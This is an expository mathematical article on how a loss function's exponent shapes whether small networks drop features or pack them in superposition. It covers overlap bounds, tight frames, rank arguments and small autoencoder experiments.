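# How a loss function's sensitivity to rare large errors shapes the geometry of learned features

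## Features, interference and the loss that scores errors

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a single number, the loss. The loss function computes this number by combining the network's errors on many inputs, most often by squaring each error and averaging the squares. Other loss functions give more or less weight to occasional large errors. The choice affects accuracy and can also affect how the network stores information. Each layer stores what it has extracted from the input in a list of numbers of limited length, and there are usually more things worth storing than numbers in the list.

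Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies networks' internal computations, have worked out most of the theory on very small models. In these models, the experimenter decides what the network has to store and can check afterwards whether and how it stored each item.

### Features as directions

The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A list of m activations marks a point in a space of m dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent in that space, for instance that a text is in French or that a picture contains a dog's snout. In the simplest account every feature has a direction of its own. When a feature fires, meaning that the property is present, the layer adds an arrow along that direction, and a stronger presence makes a longer arrow. When several features fire, their arrows add up. Write n for the number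 of features, xᵢ for the strength of feature i (zero when it does not fire) and wᵢ for its direction. The layer's activations are then

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

The best-known evidence for this account comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) recounts that the arrow from "king" to "queen" is roughly the arrow from "man" to "woman", which suggests a single direction for gender. The evidence is patchier than this famous example suggests. One set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples. In two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions,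 has a good deal of support and is enough to make the geometry of directions worth studying.

How well a linear test detects a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear tests on its activations distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy, so the activations did contain the information about the board.

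Researchers do not agree on what counts as a feature in a real network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the third. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the feature's activation changes the network's behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that are called features, from single neurons to parts of circuits. This disagreement does not affect experiments on small models, because the experimenter builds the features into the input.

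### More features than dimensions

A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular (orthogonal) directions, and a layer with m dimensions has room for only m. The world contains far more properties than that, though most of them are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues point out that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King and that most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. Such features are sparse, meaning that each fires on a small fraction of inputs. If there are n features and each fires with probability p, then on average k = np fire at once. In one experiment in *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), n was 10,000 and k was 50, so p was 0.005. If each of those features had its own dimension, every dimension would be unused on 99.5% of inputs.

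The alternative is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. The overlap of two features is the inner product of their directions, each scaled to length one. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. If we allow a small fixed overlap instead of requiring zero, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m.

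*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of superposition that requires more than crowding. The feature directions must overlap, and some procedure must be able to recover each feature's strength from the activations to within a set tolerance. The definition uses directions rather than individual neurons because one neuron can respond to several features that don't interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features on the axes of a plane, one per neuron. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions remain perpendicular, so the features still don't interfere.

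Neurons that respond to several unrelated things (polysemantic neurons) are common in large language models, and researchers have extracted millions of feature directions from such models. Both findings are consistent with superposition, but neither proves it. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that the extraction methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Researchers can inspect superposition directly in small trained models, but in large models it remains a widely held hypothesis.

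### Omission and interference

When n is larger than m, the network can represent m features without interference, on perpendicular directions, and drop the remaining n − m. Or it can pack all n features into the space and let their directions overlap. The models trained by Guo and colleagues sometimes did a mixture, dropping some features and packing in the rest, even when all features fired equally often. Dropping features and overlapping them produce different kinds of error.

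Dropping a feature, which means giving it no direction, causes omission error when that feature fires. The last step of the network, the readout, estimates each feature's strength from the activations. These contain no information about a dropped feature, so the readout can only output a constant for it. Guo and colleagues give a formula for the mean squared error of the best constant. For a feature that fires with probability p, always at strength 1, this error is p − p². Always outputting zero gives an error of p. With p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0099 and 0.01, so choosing the best constant barely helps. Either way, the estimate is exactly or nearly right on 99 inputs out of 100 and almost entirely wrong on the other one.

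Packing causes interference. The simplest readout takes the inner product of the activations with each feature's direction. If all directions have length one, the estimate for feature i is

xᵢ + (sum over the other features j of overlapᵢⱼ × xⱼ).

The first term is the correct value. The sum is the interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with this one. For example, if three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first feature fires, at strength 1, the estimates are 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the two absent ones. If all three fire equally, their vectors cancel and the activations are zero, as they are when no feature fires, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

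With more dimensions, features can overlap much less. Interference is then typically a small spurious activation along the directions of absent features, as *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes for language models. It is also frequent, because any active feature that overlaps with an absent one contributes to it.

Interference can occasionally help. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on word occurrences in text, and its directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped. Because the two words tend to appear together, the presence of one pushed the estimate of the other the right way. Many of the simplest models exclude this benefit by making features independent, which leaves interference close to pure noise.

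A layer that represents features in mutually perpendicular directions can represent at most as many features as it has dimensions. If the task involves n features and the layer has m dimensions, with n > m, the layer leaves out at least n − m features.

### How a loss weighs errors

Which arrangement is better depends on the loss function, because it determines how heavily a few large errors count against many small ones. In *Non-Quadratic Losses*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Lall and Boyd describe the loss function as expressing how much we object to errors of each size. They add that the choice of loss shapes the distribution of errors the fitted model makes.

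One family of losses raises the absolute size of each error to a power q, called the loss exponent, and averages the results. Squared error is the case q = 2. Hanson and Burr (1987), in *Minkowski-r Back-Propagation*, trained neural networks with other values. Increasing q emphasizes large errors more, and as q grows the loss approaches a rule on which only the largest error counts. This is because training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, and an error of size e contributes to the gradient in proportion to e raised to the power q − 1. An error of 1 therefore contributes ten times as much as an error of 0.1 under squared error, and a thousand times as much when q = 4.

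Hanson and Burr also found an early hint that the exponent q can change what a network learns internally. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to separate two interlocking clusters of points, which takes at least three straight cuts. A typical run with q = 2 used five. With q = 3, the network relied mainly on three and stacked the redundant cuts near the middle. This was one small problem about boundaries between classes, so it is weak evidence about overlapping features.

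Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on one input in a hundred. One network represents the feature with a direction, but interference makes its estimate wrong by 0.1 on every input. Another network has no direction for the feature and its estimate is always zero, so it is wrong by 1 when the feature fires and exact otherwise.

| Loss exponent q | Error of 0.1 on every input | Error of 1 on one input in a hundred |
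|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The two networks have equal loss under squared error. Under the fourth power, the network that dropped the feature has a loss a hundred times higher, while with q = 1 its loss is ten times lower. The values in the right-hand column are the same for every q because 1 raised to any power is 1. Constant interference of size a contributes a^q to the loss and omission contributes p, so the two are equal when a = p^(1/q). At p = 0.01, this gives a = 0.1 for squared error and about 0.32 for the fourth power. The higher exponent therefore roughly triples the level of constant interference above which dropping the feature gives a lower loss.

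Counting the whole layer changes the figures somewhat. Dropping features leaves m of them with no error, while packing spreads error over all n, so the two losses are equal when a^q = p(n − m)/n. With twice as many features as dimensions and p still at 0.01, a is about 0.07 for squared error and 0.27 for the fourth power.

The example assumes that interference stays at 0.1, but real interference depends on which other features fire. If ten active features each overlap with an eleventh by 0.1, all with the same sign, their interference adds up to an error of 1. This is as large as the error from an omission, and the fourth-power loss penalises it just as heavily. A high exponent therefore favours whichever arrangement has the smaller large errors, which need not be packing. Nor can a be chosen freely, since it depends on n, m and how many features fire together. If the readout has a threshold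 that removes small values, as in the small ReLU model that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022, an interference of 0.1 may add nothing to the loss under any exponent.

Still, the exponent can affect which features a network learns to handle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons on a task with 100 sparse features. Under squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest, but under the fourth power of the error it handled all 100 about equally well. It remains unclear in general when the exponent changes the arrangement of features.

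Whether a network drops a feature or packs it in with others matters to people who try to interpret its internals, for example with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate feature directions. They can't find a dropped feature, and their readings of a packed one include interference from other features. If the loss helps determine which of these happens, they also need to know what loss the network was trained on before they trust their readings.

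## Average overlap and largest overlap between feature directions

When a layer represents n features in m dimensions and n is greater than m, some of the feature directions must overlap. Every pair can overlap slightly, or most pairs can be perpendicular while a few coincide. Two measures of this overlap are the mean squared overlap over all pairs and the coherence, which is the largest absolute overlap of any pair. An arrangement with the lowest possible mean can still have the highest possible coherence.

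The loss depends only on these overlaps if features fire one at a time, equally often and at strength 1, with unit-length directions and the simple inner-product readout. The error in the estimate of an absent feature is then its overlap with the feature that fires. Averaging the absolute errors raised to the power q gives, up to a constant factor, the average of |overlap|^q over all pairs. Squared error (q = 2) therefore measures the mean squared overlap, and as q grows, the largest overlap increasingly dominates the average.

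### The lowest possible overlap

Put the overlaps of all n directions in an n × n table. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, so the diagonal consists of ones. Because the directions have only m dimensions, at most m of the table's eigenvalues differ from zero, and the eigenvalues add up to n, the sum of the diagonal. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal, at n/m each, and then it comes to n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − m)/m for the other n(n − 1) entries, so

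mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

An arrangement reaches this floor exactly when it is a tight frame, meaning that its directions cover the space evenly. In a tight frame, the squared inner products of any unit vector with all n directions add up to n/m. Tight frames are easy to make, because any number of orthonormal bases (sets of m mutually perpendicular unit directions) together form one.

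The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of the mean square. This gives the Welch bound:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

Equality requires a tight frame in which all pairs overlap by the same absolute amount, called an equiangular tight frame (ETF). The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane are an ETF, and their overlaps of −0.5 have exactly the size that the bound requires. But ETFs are rare. Chen, Gonzales and colleagues (2019), in *Universal optimal configurations for the p-frame potentials*, note that one can exist only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2. Glazyrin and Park (2019), in *Repeated minimizers of p-frame energies*, list only 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23 as dimensions with a known ETF of this maximum size. The one in 23 dimensions has 276 directions, and every pair overlaps by 0.2 or −0.2.

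Shi and colleagues derive a floor on error from the floor on mean squared overlap. For uncorrelated features with mean zero and the same variance σ², the simple readout has average interference of at least σ²(n − m)/m per feature, or σ²n(n − m)/m in total. A linear readout with other weights can reduce the total squared error to σ²(n − m), the same error as dropping n − m features. On a tight frame, it does this by multiplying both the signal and the interference in every estimate by m/n, so their ratio stays the same. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that no linear readout can improve on the floor for that ratio. If we rescale the readout to return each feature's own signal at full strength, the mean squared interference between pairs is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), whatever directions the readout uses.

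### Four directions in a plane

The smallest example in which minimizing the mean squared overlap does not guarantee the smallest maximum overlap has n = 4 and m = 2. One arrangement uses two perpendicular directions twice each, and another places four lines 45 degrees apart. Each arrangement has six pairs to compare.

| | Two copies of a perpendicular pair | Four lines 45° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute overlaps of the six pairs | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
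| Mean absolute overlap | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean fourth power | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Largest overlap | 1 | 0.71 |

Both arrangements are tight frames, so both reach the minimum average squared overlap of 1/3, and a penalty on squared overlaps is equal for the two. A penalty on fourth powers is twice as high for the doubled pair. With q = 1, which penalizes absolute overlaps, the doubled pair has the lower penalty because all its overlap is concentrated in two pairs of directions.

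The mean square is also the same for every arrangement in between. If the two copies start on top of each other and one rotates by an angle θ, the six overlaps have absolute values cos θ, cos θ, sin θ, sin θ, 0 and 0. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, their mean square remains 1/3 throughout the rotation. Their mean fourth power falls steadily from 1/3 to 1/6 as θ goes from 0 to 45 degrees. Training a network to minimize squared overlaps alone would therefore not favor any of these angles, while training it to minimize fourth powers would lead to 45 degrees.

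In this case, according to Chen and colleagues, the doubled pair minimises the mean of |overlap|^q for every q below 2, all tight frames tie for the minimum at q = 2, and the four evenly spaced lines are the only minimiser for every q above 2. More generally, Glazyrin and Park recount that for q below 2, repeated copies of one orthonormal basis are the only minimiser whenever m divides n. *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential* (2011) proves a continuous version for probability distributions over directions, where the minimisers are again concentrated on a single orthonormal basis.

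The best arrangement does not always change at exactly q = 2. With three directions in a plane, a perpendicular pair with one member repeated has a single overlap of 1, while the 120-degree arrangement has three overlaps of 0.5. Their totals, 1 and 3 × 0.5^q, are equal at q = log 3/log 2, about 1.58. Under squared error (q = 2), the 120-degree arrangement has the lower total, because three directions on two perpendicular lines are not a tight frame. For larger odd numbers of directions in the plane, Ben Av, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Phase transitions for the minimizers of the pth frame potentials in R²*, found numerical signs of several changes of arrangement between 1.58 and 2. For five or more directions in the plane, the problem also remains unsolved for some exponents above 2.

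Glazyrin and Park show that for q above 2, the mean of |overlap|^q is at least the Welch bound raised to the power q, and that only an equiangular tight frame (ETF) attains this. An ETF, where one exists, therefore minimizes this mean for every q above 2. No four directions in the plane form an ETF, and their lowest possible mean fourth power is 1/6, compared with 1/9 from the Welch bound. Chen and colleagues show that as q goes to infinity, the arrangements that minimize the mean approach those with the lowest possible coherence.

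All these results treat a direction and its opposite as the same line. In the doubled pair, the two features on each line could point in opposite directions without changing any number in the table. For recovery, though, an overlap of −1 can be much less harmful than an overlap of 1. Two features that share a direction are impossible to tell apart, but a readout with a threshold can separate two that point in opposite directions, as long as they are never negative and don't fire together.

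### Random directions

Random directions are a useful baseline because they involve no optimisation. The squared overlap of two random unit directions averages 1/m. With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, this average is 0.0010, about 11% above the lowest possible mean of 0.0009. This gap shrinks as n/m grows.

Even that gap almost disappears with a better readout. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random arrangements with between 4.5 and 85.3 times as many features as dimensions. With the best linear readout for each, the mean squared interference was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor. Forty published dictionaries, most of them from sparse autoencoders, did slightly worse than random ones of the same shape. A mean close to the floor is therefore not evidence that training produced an unusually good arrangement.

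The largest overlap is much larger than the typical one. Two random directions overlap by more than x with probability at most 2 exp(−mx²/2), and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above x is less than n² exp(−mx²/2). This bound falls to 1 at x = 2√(log n/m), which estimates the largest overlap. In the example the estimate is 0.19, while the typical overlap and the Welch bound are both 0.03. The square of the largest overlap is roughly 4 log n times the typical square, or about 37 times here. This estimate applies when log n is small compared with m. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) derives separate limiting laws for cases where log n is comparable to m or exceeds it.

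The mean fourth power of the overlap reflects part of this difference. It is about 3/m² for random directions and about 1/m² for an ETF with n well above m, although the mean squares nearly agree. But a lower bound in Chen and colleagues implies that when n is far above m², no arrangement has a mean fourth power much below 3/(m(m + 2)), the value for random directions. A fourth-power penalty on overlaps can therefore improve little on random directions in a layer this crowded.

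### When several features fire together

So far we have assumed that only one feature fires at a time. When several fire, their contributions to the interference add up. If at most k features fire and none is stronger than 1, the sum cannot exceed k times the largest overlap.

Guaranteeing that interference stays below ε when k features are active requires the largest overlap to be at most ε/k. The Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be, and Shi and colleagues conclude that for n ≥ 2m, where n is the number of features and m is the width, the guarantee requires m to be of order k²/ε² or more. For a fixed ε, doubling the number of active features therefore quadruples the minimum width.

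Typical interference grows much more slowly. Overlaps between random directions are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel. Each squared overlap averages 1/m, so the square of the total interference from k overlaps averages k/m, and its typical size is √(k/m). With m = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 0.1. The guarantee for the random arrangement above only limits interference to 10 × 0.19 = 1.9, which is too weak to be useful because an error of 1 already makes an absent feature look fully present.

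The guarantee is so pessimistic because it must hold even when every active feature has the largest possible overlap with the same other feature, all with the same sign. Among random directions, very few pairs have an overlap close to the largest. In an equiangular tight frame (ETF), every pair has the largest overlap, but the signs vary, so the interference from a random set of active features still mostly cancels.

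Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, made the typical case precise. The directions are random, the set of k active features is fixed independently of them, and no feature is stronger than 1. In the absence of noise, every estimate is then within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2n/δ).

The required width now grows in proportion to k. With n = 10,000, k = 10, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 1,160 dimensions. If we instead bound the error by k times the largest overlap, the same accuracy requires a coherence of 0.05, which random directions reach at about 14,700 dimensions. That is more dimensions than features, so superposition would be unnecessary.

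The logarithm in the formula accounts for rare, large interference. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a typical feature receives interference of about 0.1, but the largest value across 10,000 features on a single input is nearly four times that. Vompa also simulated the failures, with 40,000 trials per setting, 2 to 24 active features and up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions. Treating the interference as normally distributed predicted the failure rate well in the settings relevant to a guarantee, where failures were rare.

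Vompa cites a theorem by Garg and colleagues (2026) that any linear readout needs a width almost proportional to k² if it is to work for every possible set of k features, so the k² in the worst case is not due to coherence alone. A smaller width can be enough if the readout only has to succeed on a given set with high probability. Whether this weaker guarantee is sufficient depends on the inputs. Interference can still grow in proportion to k if features whose overlaps have the same sign tend to fire together, or if an adversary chooses the inputs.

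### Guarantees for the small ReLU model

The readout in Elhage and colleagues' small model applies its threshold by adding a constant, usually a negative one, to each inner product and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) asked when this readout identifies exactly which features fired. They assumed that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and they chose the directions instead of training them. They counted the readout as successful if its outputs were positive for exactly the features that fired, a different criterion from low squared error.

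The ETF with 276 directions in 23 dimensions illustrates their worst-case result. Any two of its directions overlap by 0.2 or −0.2. If two features fire, an absent feature receives at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and a firing one keeps at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them. If three fire, an absent feature can reach 0.6 and a firing one can fall to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so no threshold works for every set of three. This argument requires a feature with enough positive and enough negative overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that an ETF of n directions in m dimensions always has one when n > m + 1, and that at most one feature in such an ETF has overlaps predominantly of one sign. The largest number of features k that can always fire together safely is then the reciprocal of the coherence, rounded up, halved and rounded down. For n much larger than m, this is about √m/2. For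 directions with random Gaussian entries, they prove that the largest safe k is at least of order √(m/log n) and at most of order √m, each with probability at least 90%.

Random inputs allow many more active features than the worst case does. If each feature fires independently with probability p, the directions form a tight frame, and the coherence is well below 1/log n, then the readout identifies the firing features with high probability for an expected number of active features k = np up to order m/log n. Here the directions are fixed and the inputs are random, whereas Vompa fixed the active set and drew the directions at random. Both proofs reach the same dependence on k, which makes it more credible that the k² comes from the worst case and not from superposition itself.

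The theorem's constants are conservative, though. With n = 10,000, m = 1,000 and a 1% failure rate, it guarantees nothing unless the coherence is below about 0.05, whereas random directions have a coherence of about 0.19. Even at a coherence of 0.03, close to the Welch bound, it covers only 3 or 4 active features on average, while the worst-case argument covers any set of up to about 17. The theorem's better scaling begins to matter only in layers with many thousands of dimensions. It therefore describes how capacity grows with width, but gives a poor estimate of the capacity of a layer of ordinary size.

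Neither result shows that training finds such arrangements. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies trained copies of the ReLU model using Elhage and colleagues' measure of the share of a dimension that a feature occupies. For unit directions, this share is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. The shares add up to at most m. The paper proves that if they add up to exactly m, the features divide into mutually perpendicular groups, each of which is a tight frame within its own subspace.

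The proof assumes that the features use all m dimensions. The evidence for this assumption comes from 3,200 training runs on squared error, with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and a wide range of firing probabilities. In every run, the shares added up to approximately m, falling slightly short when features fired rarely.

A tight frame guarantees a low average overlap but does not determine the largest one. In both four-direction arrangements, each feature occupies half a dimension and the shares add up to 2. The dimension share per feature therefore cannot distinguish the arrangements either, even though one of them has two pairs of features, each pair lying on a single line.

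## Squared error with a linear readout: packing and dropping cost the same

The two arrangements of four directions in a plane tied on mean squared overlap when every direction had length one and every feature was read at full strength. A network in training can change the lengths, learn separate readout weights, and give some features no direction. If the readout is linear, dropping features, letting several features share a direction, and spreading all the directions evenly can then all reach the same minimum squared error.

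### The rank argument

Suppose exactly one of n features fires on each input, always at strength 1, and all n features fire equally often. There are then n possible inputs. A linear encoder turns each input into m activations, and a linear decoder, the readout, turns those activations into n estimates. Neither has a bias. Together they form an n × n matrix M, whose column i contains the network's n estimates when feature i fires. For a perfect network, M would be the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared error summed over all n inputs is therefore the sum of the squared entries of I − M.

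All the estimates pass through only m activations, so M has rank at most m. This means that at least n − m mutually perpendicular input patterns produce no output at all. A pattern here is any weighted combination of features, scaled to length one. When the output for such a pattern is zero, the squared error is 1. The sum of the squared entries of a table equals its total squared error over any complete set of perpendicular patterns, so the lost patterns alone contribute at least n − m. Hence

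total squared error ≥ n − m.

As Shi and colleagues point out, any encoder with full rank, meaning one that uses all m dimensions, can reach this minimum. It loses n − m perpendicular patterns and retains m others, and a decoder equal to the encoder's pseudoinverse restores the retained ones perfectly. The angles between the feature directions don't affect the error as long as the decoder is the best one for them.

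The angles only determine how the error is divided among the features. Borobia and colleagues describe this division using each feature's leverage, a number between 0 and 1. The leverages of all the features add up to m. When a feature with leverage h fires, the best decoder estimates its value as h instead of 1. This shortfall adds (1 − h)² to the squared error, and interference with the other features adds h(1 − h), for a total of 1 − h. The sum over all n features is again n − m.

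With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, dropping gives 1,000 features a leverage of 1 and omits the other 9,000, which have a leverage of 0. A tight frame packs in all 10,000, each with a leverage of 0.1. The total squared error is 9,000 either way. But with packing, the linear readout estimates a firing feature at only a tenth of its true value. This underestimate accounts for 0.81 of the error of 0.9 per input, and interference accounts for the other 0.09.

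### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has n = 3 and m = 2, so the minimum squared error is 1, and it is small enough to work out for other loss exponents. The figures below come from direct calculation, not from a published source. Each figure is the sum of |error|^q over the three inputs and three outputs, using the best linear decoder for that arrangement.

If the network drops one feature, the only error has size 1 and occurs when that feature fires. If two features share a direction and the third is perpendicular to it, the decoder receives the same signal whichever of the two fires. Its best estimate is 1/2 for both, which gives two errors of size 1/2 on each of those two inputs. If the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, the best decoder estimates 2/3 for the feature that fired and −1/3 for each of the others, so all nine errors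 have size 1/3.

| Arrangement | Nonzero errors | Total for exponent q | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | one of size 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two features share a direction | four of size 1/2 | 2^(2 − q) | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Equilateral triangle | nine of size 1/3 | 3^(2 − q) | 3 | 1 | 1/9 |

At q = 2, all three arrangements have the same loss. At q = 4, the triangle's loss is one ninth that of dropping. At q = 1, the order reverses, so dropping is best.

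No other arrangement beats the triangle when q is above 2. By the rank argument, the nine squared errors add up to at least 1, whatever the encoder and decoder. For a given sum of squares, a higher power has the smallest total when all the errors are equally large, as they are in the triangle. When q is below 2, the total is smallest when a single error accounts for the whole sum. With two or more surplus features, no arrangement can both reach the minimum squared error and make all n² errors equal, so this proof no longer identifies the best arrangement.

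In the earlier comparison of overlaps, the triangle already did better than the shared direction at q = 2. Reading each firing feature at full strength gives a total squared error of 1.5 for the triangle and 2 for the shared direction. A decoder that can shrink its estimates reduces both errors to 1, which removes the triangle's advantage.

### Training small linear autoencoders on four losses

In July 2026 Linda and Phil, who give only their first names, posted *MSE loss does not generate superposition* (MSE is mean squared error) on the forum LessWrong. They trained bias-free linear autoencoders, networks that compressed 3, 4 or 5 features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. Each of these training sets contained every possible input with exactly one active feature. A further set-up had 5 features with two active at a time. They trained each set-up five times on each of four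 losses: squared error, the fourth power of the error, binary cross-entropy and cross-entropy.

With squared error, the learned directions differed from run to run, and two features often ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. This is expected from the rank argument, because gradient descent stops rotating the directions once the loss reaches its minimum.

The fourth power did give a clear pattern. The directions spread out, and they avoided being opposite as much as coinciding. A linear readout makes an equally large error in both cases, and raising the error to the fourth power removes its sign.

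Binary cross-entropy treats each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction. With three features, it produced superposition. With four or five, the networks represented two features on roughly perpendicular directions and gave the rest very short ones. Linda and Phil suspect that this loss penalises positive interference especially heavily. The networks' lack of a bias could also explain the result. Under this loss, an output of zero means a probability of one half, so each output should be positive when its own feature fires and negative when any other does. Without a bias, the boundary between positive and negative is a straight line through the origin. This line can separate one direction from the others only if the angle between that direction's two neighbours, measured through that direction, exceeds 180 degrees. For four directions in a plane, these angles add up to 720 degrees, so they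 cannot all exceed 180. For three evenly spaced directions, each angle is 240 degrees, so a line can separate each direction from the other two. With a bias, a line could separate any one of many points on a circle from the rest, so this result may not apply to ordinary networks trained with binary cross-entropy.

Ordinary cross-entropy converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The output for the correct feature then only has to be larger than the others, which is possible for any number of different directions around a circle. The authors judged this loss best at producing superposition. But it assumes a single correct answer, so it only suits inputs with one active feature. When two of five features fired at once, the geometry was irregular under all the losses.

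These experiments are very small, and the post shows the geometry in pictures, without a numerical measure of how far apart the directions were. Its authors consider their mathematics the stronger evidence. They also acknowledge that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had already found this difference between squared error and higher exponents.

### What the post left unproved

Linda and Phil compared the squared error of three encodings of n features in m dimensions: one feature per neuron with the rest dropped, several features per neuron, and random directions for all features. When one feature is active, the first two have the same loss per input, (n − m)/n. Random directions do slightly worse, at (n − 1)/(n + m − 1). With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.909 against 0.900. Linda and Phil also checked two symmetrical arrangements, the triangle in two dimensions and the regular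 tetrahedron in three, and found that both had exactly the same loss as dropping features.

They list four gaps in the argument:

- For several features per neuron, the calculation assumes that n/m is large or a whole number.
- With more than one active feature, the losses for the two non-superposed encodings are only upper estimates. The authors note that lower true values would strengthen their case.
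- Random directions stand in for superposition in general, although the triangle and tetrahedron show that better arrangements exist.
- The calculations cover inputs with exactly k active features, but not inputs with fewer.

They also conjectured that when only one feature is active, every encoding that uses all the neurons has the same squared error if the decoder is tuned optimally. They had a proof from the AI model Claude Opus but had not examined it closely enough to trust it.

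The rank argument proves the conjecture. For inputs with one active feature, this closes the gap about random directions, because no form of superposition can do better than n − m. It also makes the assumption about n/m unnecessary in this case. The gaps about several active features need a separate argument.

The proof also shows that giving each feature its own scale would remove very little of the apparent disadvantage of random directions. The authors had used a single scale for all the estimates and supposed that this explained the difference. If the decoder keeps the encoder's directions and adjusts only the scales, its lowest total error is n minus the sum of the features' dimension shares, the measure from Elhage and colleagues' work that adds up to at most m. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the shares add up to about 909, which leaves an error of about 9,091 instead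 of the minimum of 9,000. To reach that minimum, the decoder has to read each feature along a somewhat different direction from the one the encoder uses.

### Several active features and a bias

Borobia and colleagues prove that a linear network's expected squared error depends on the inputs only through their second moments, which are the average squared strength of each feature and the average product of the strengths of each pair. If the features are independent, equally frequent and zero on average, the average products are zero and the rank argument applies unchanged, however many features are active at once.

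*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) calculates how much an autoencoder can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero. Each feature fires independently with probability p, its strength is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the decoder shares the encoder's weights. In the linear case, the reduction is p times the mean squared strength of a firing feature, times the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of inner products between the feature directions. Each term is at most 1, and at most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum is at most m for any geometry. Sparsity changes the size of the loss but doesn't favor packing or dropping.

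This result qualifies a claim by Elhage and colleagues that it is never worthwhile for a linear model to represent more features than it has dimensions. Their approximate loss for the linear model has one term for features that the model represents too weakly and another for interference. For the triangle, where each direction has a squared length of 2/3, the first term is 3 × 1/9 and the second is 6 × 1/9. The total is 1, the same as for dropping a feature. So packing never lowers a linear model's loss, but if all features matter equally, packing doesn't have to raise the loss either.

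Features that are either absent or present at strength 1 have a nonzero average, but the best bias effectively subtracts it, as Prieto and colleagues note. The minimum loss for independent features is then (n − m)(p − p²) for every full-rank encoder. In the smallest example, two features point in opposite directions in one dimension. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, regardless of p. The total equals the variance of one feature, which is also the loss from dropping one of the two.

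Without a bias, packing and dropping features no longer give exactly the same error. Take 5 features in two dimensions with exactly two active, as in the forum experiment. The expected squared error, summed over the five outputs, is 1.40 for a regular pentagon and 1.08 for a network that represents two features and drops three. Networks can reach the minimum of 0.90 by reserving one dimension for the sum of all the features. This sum is always 2 here, so that dimension supplies the constant that a bias would have provided. The pentagon's five directions add up to zero, so it discards the sum. With a bias, the pentagon and the network that drops three features both have an error of 0.60. This supports the authors' suspicion that encodings do not all have the same loss when more than one feature is active, but the difference comes from the missing constant, not from interference itself.

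The effect is much smaller in larger layers. For a bias-free layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 independent features that each fire with probability 0.005, the best achievable loss is about 45, and the choice of encoder can change it by at most 0.25.

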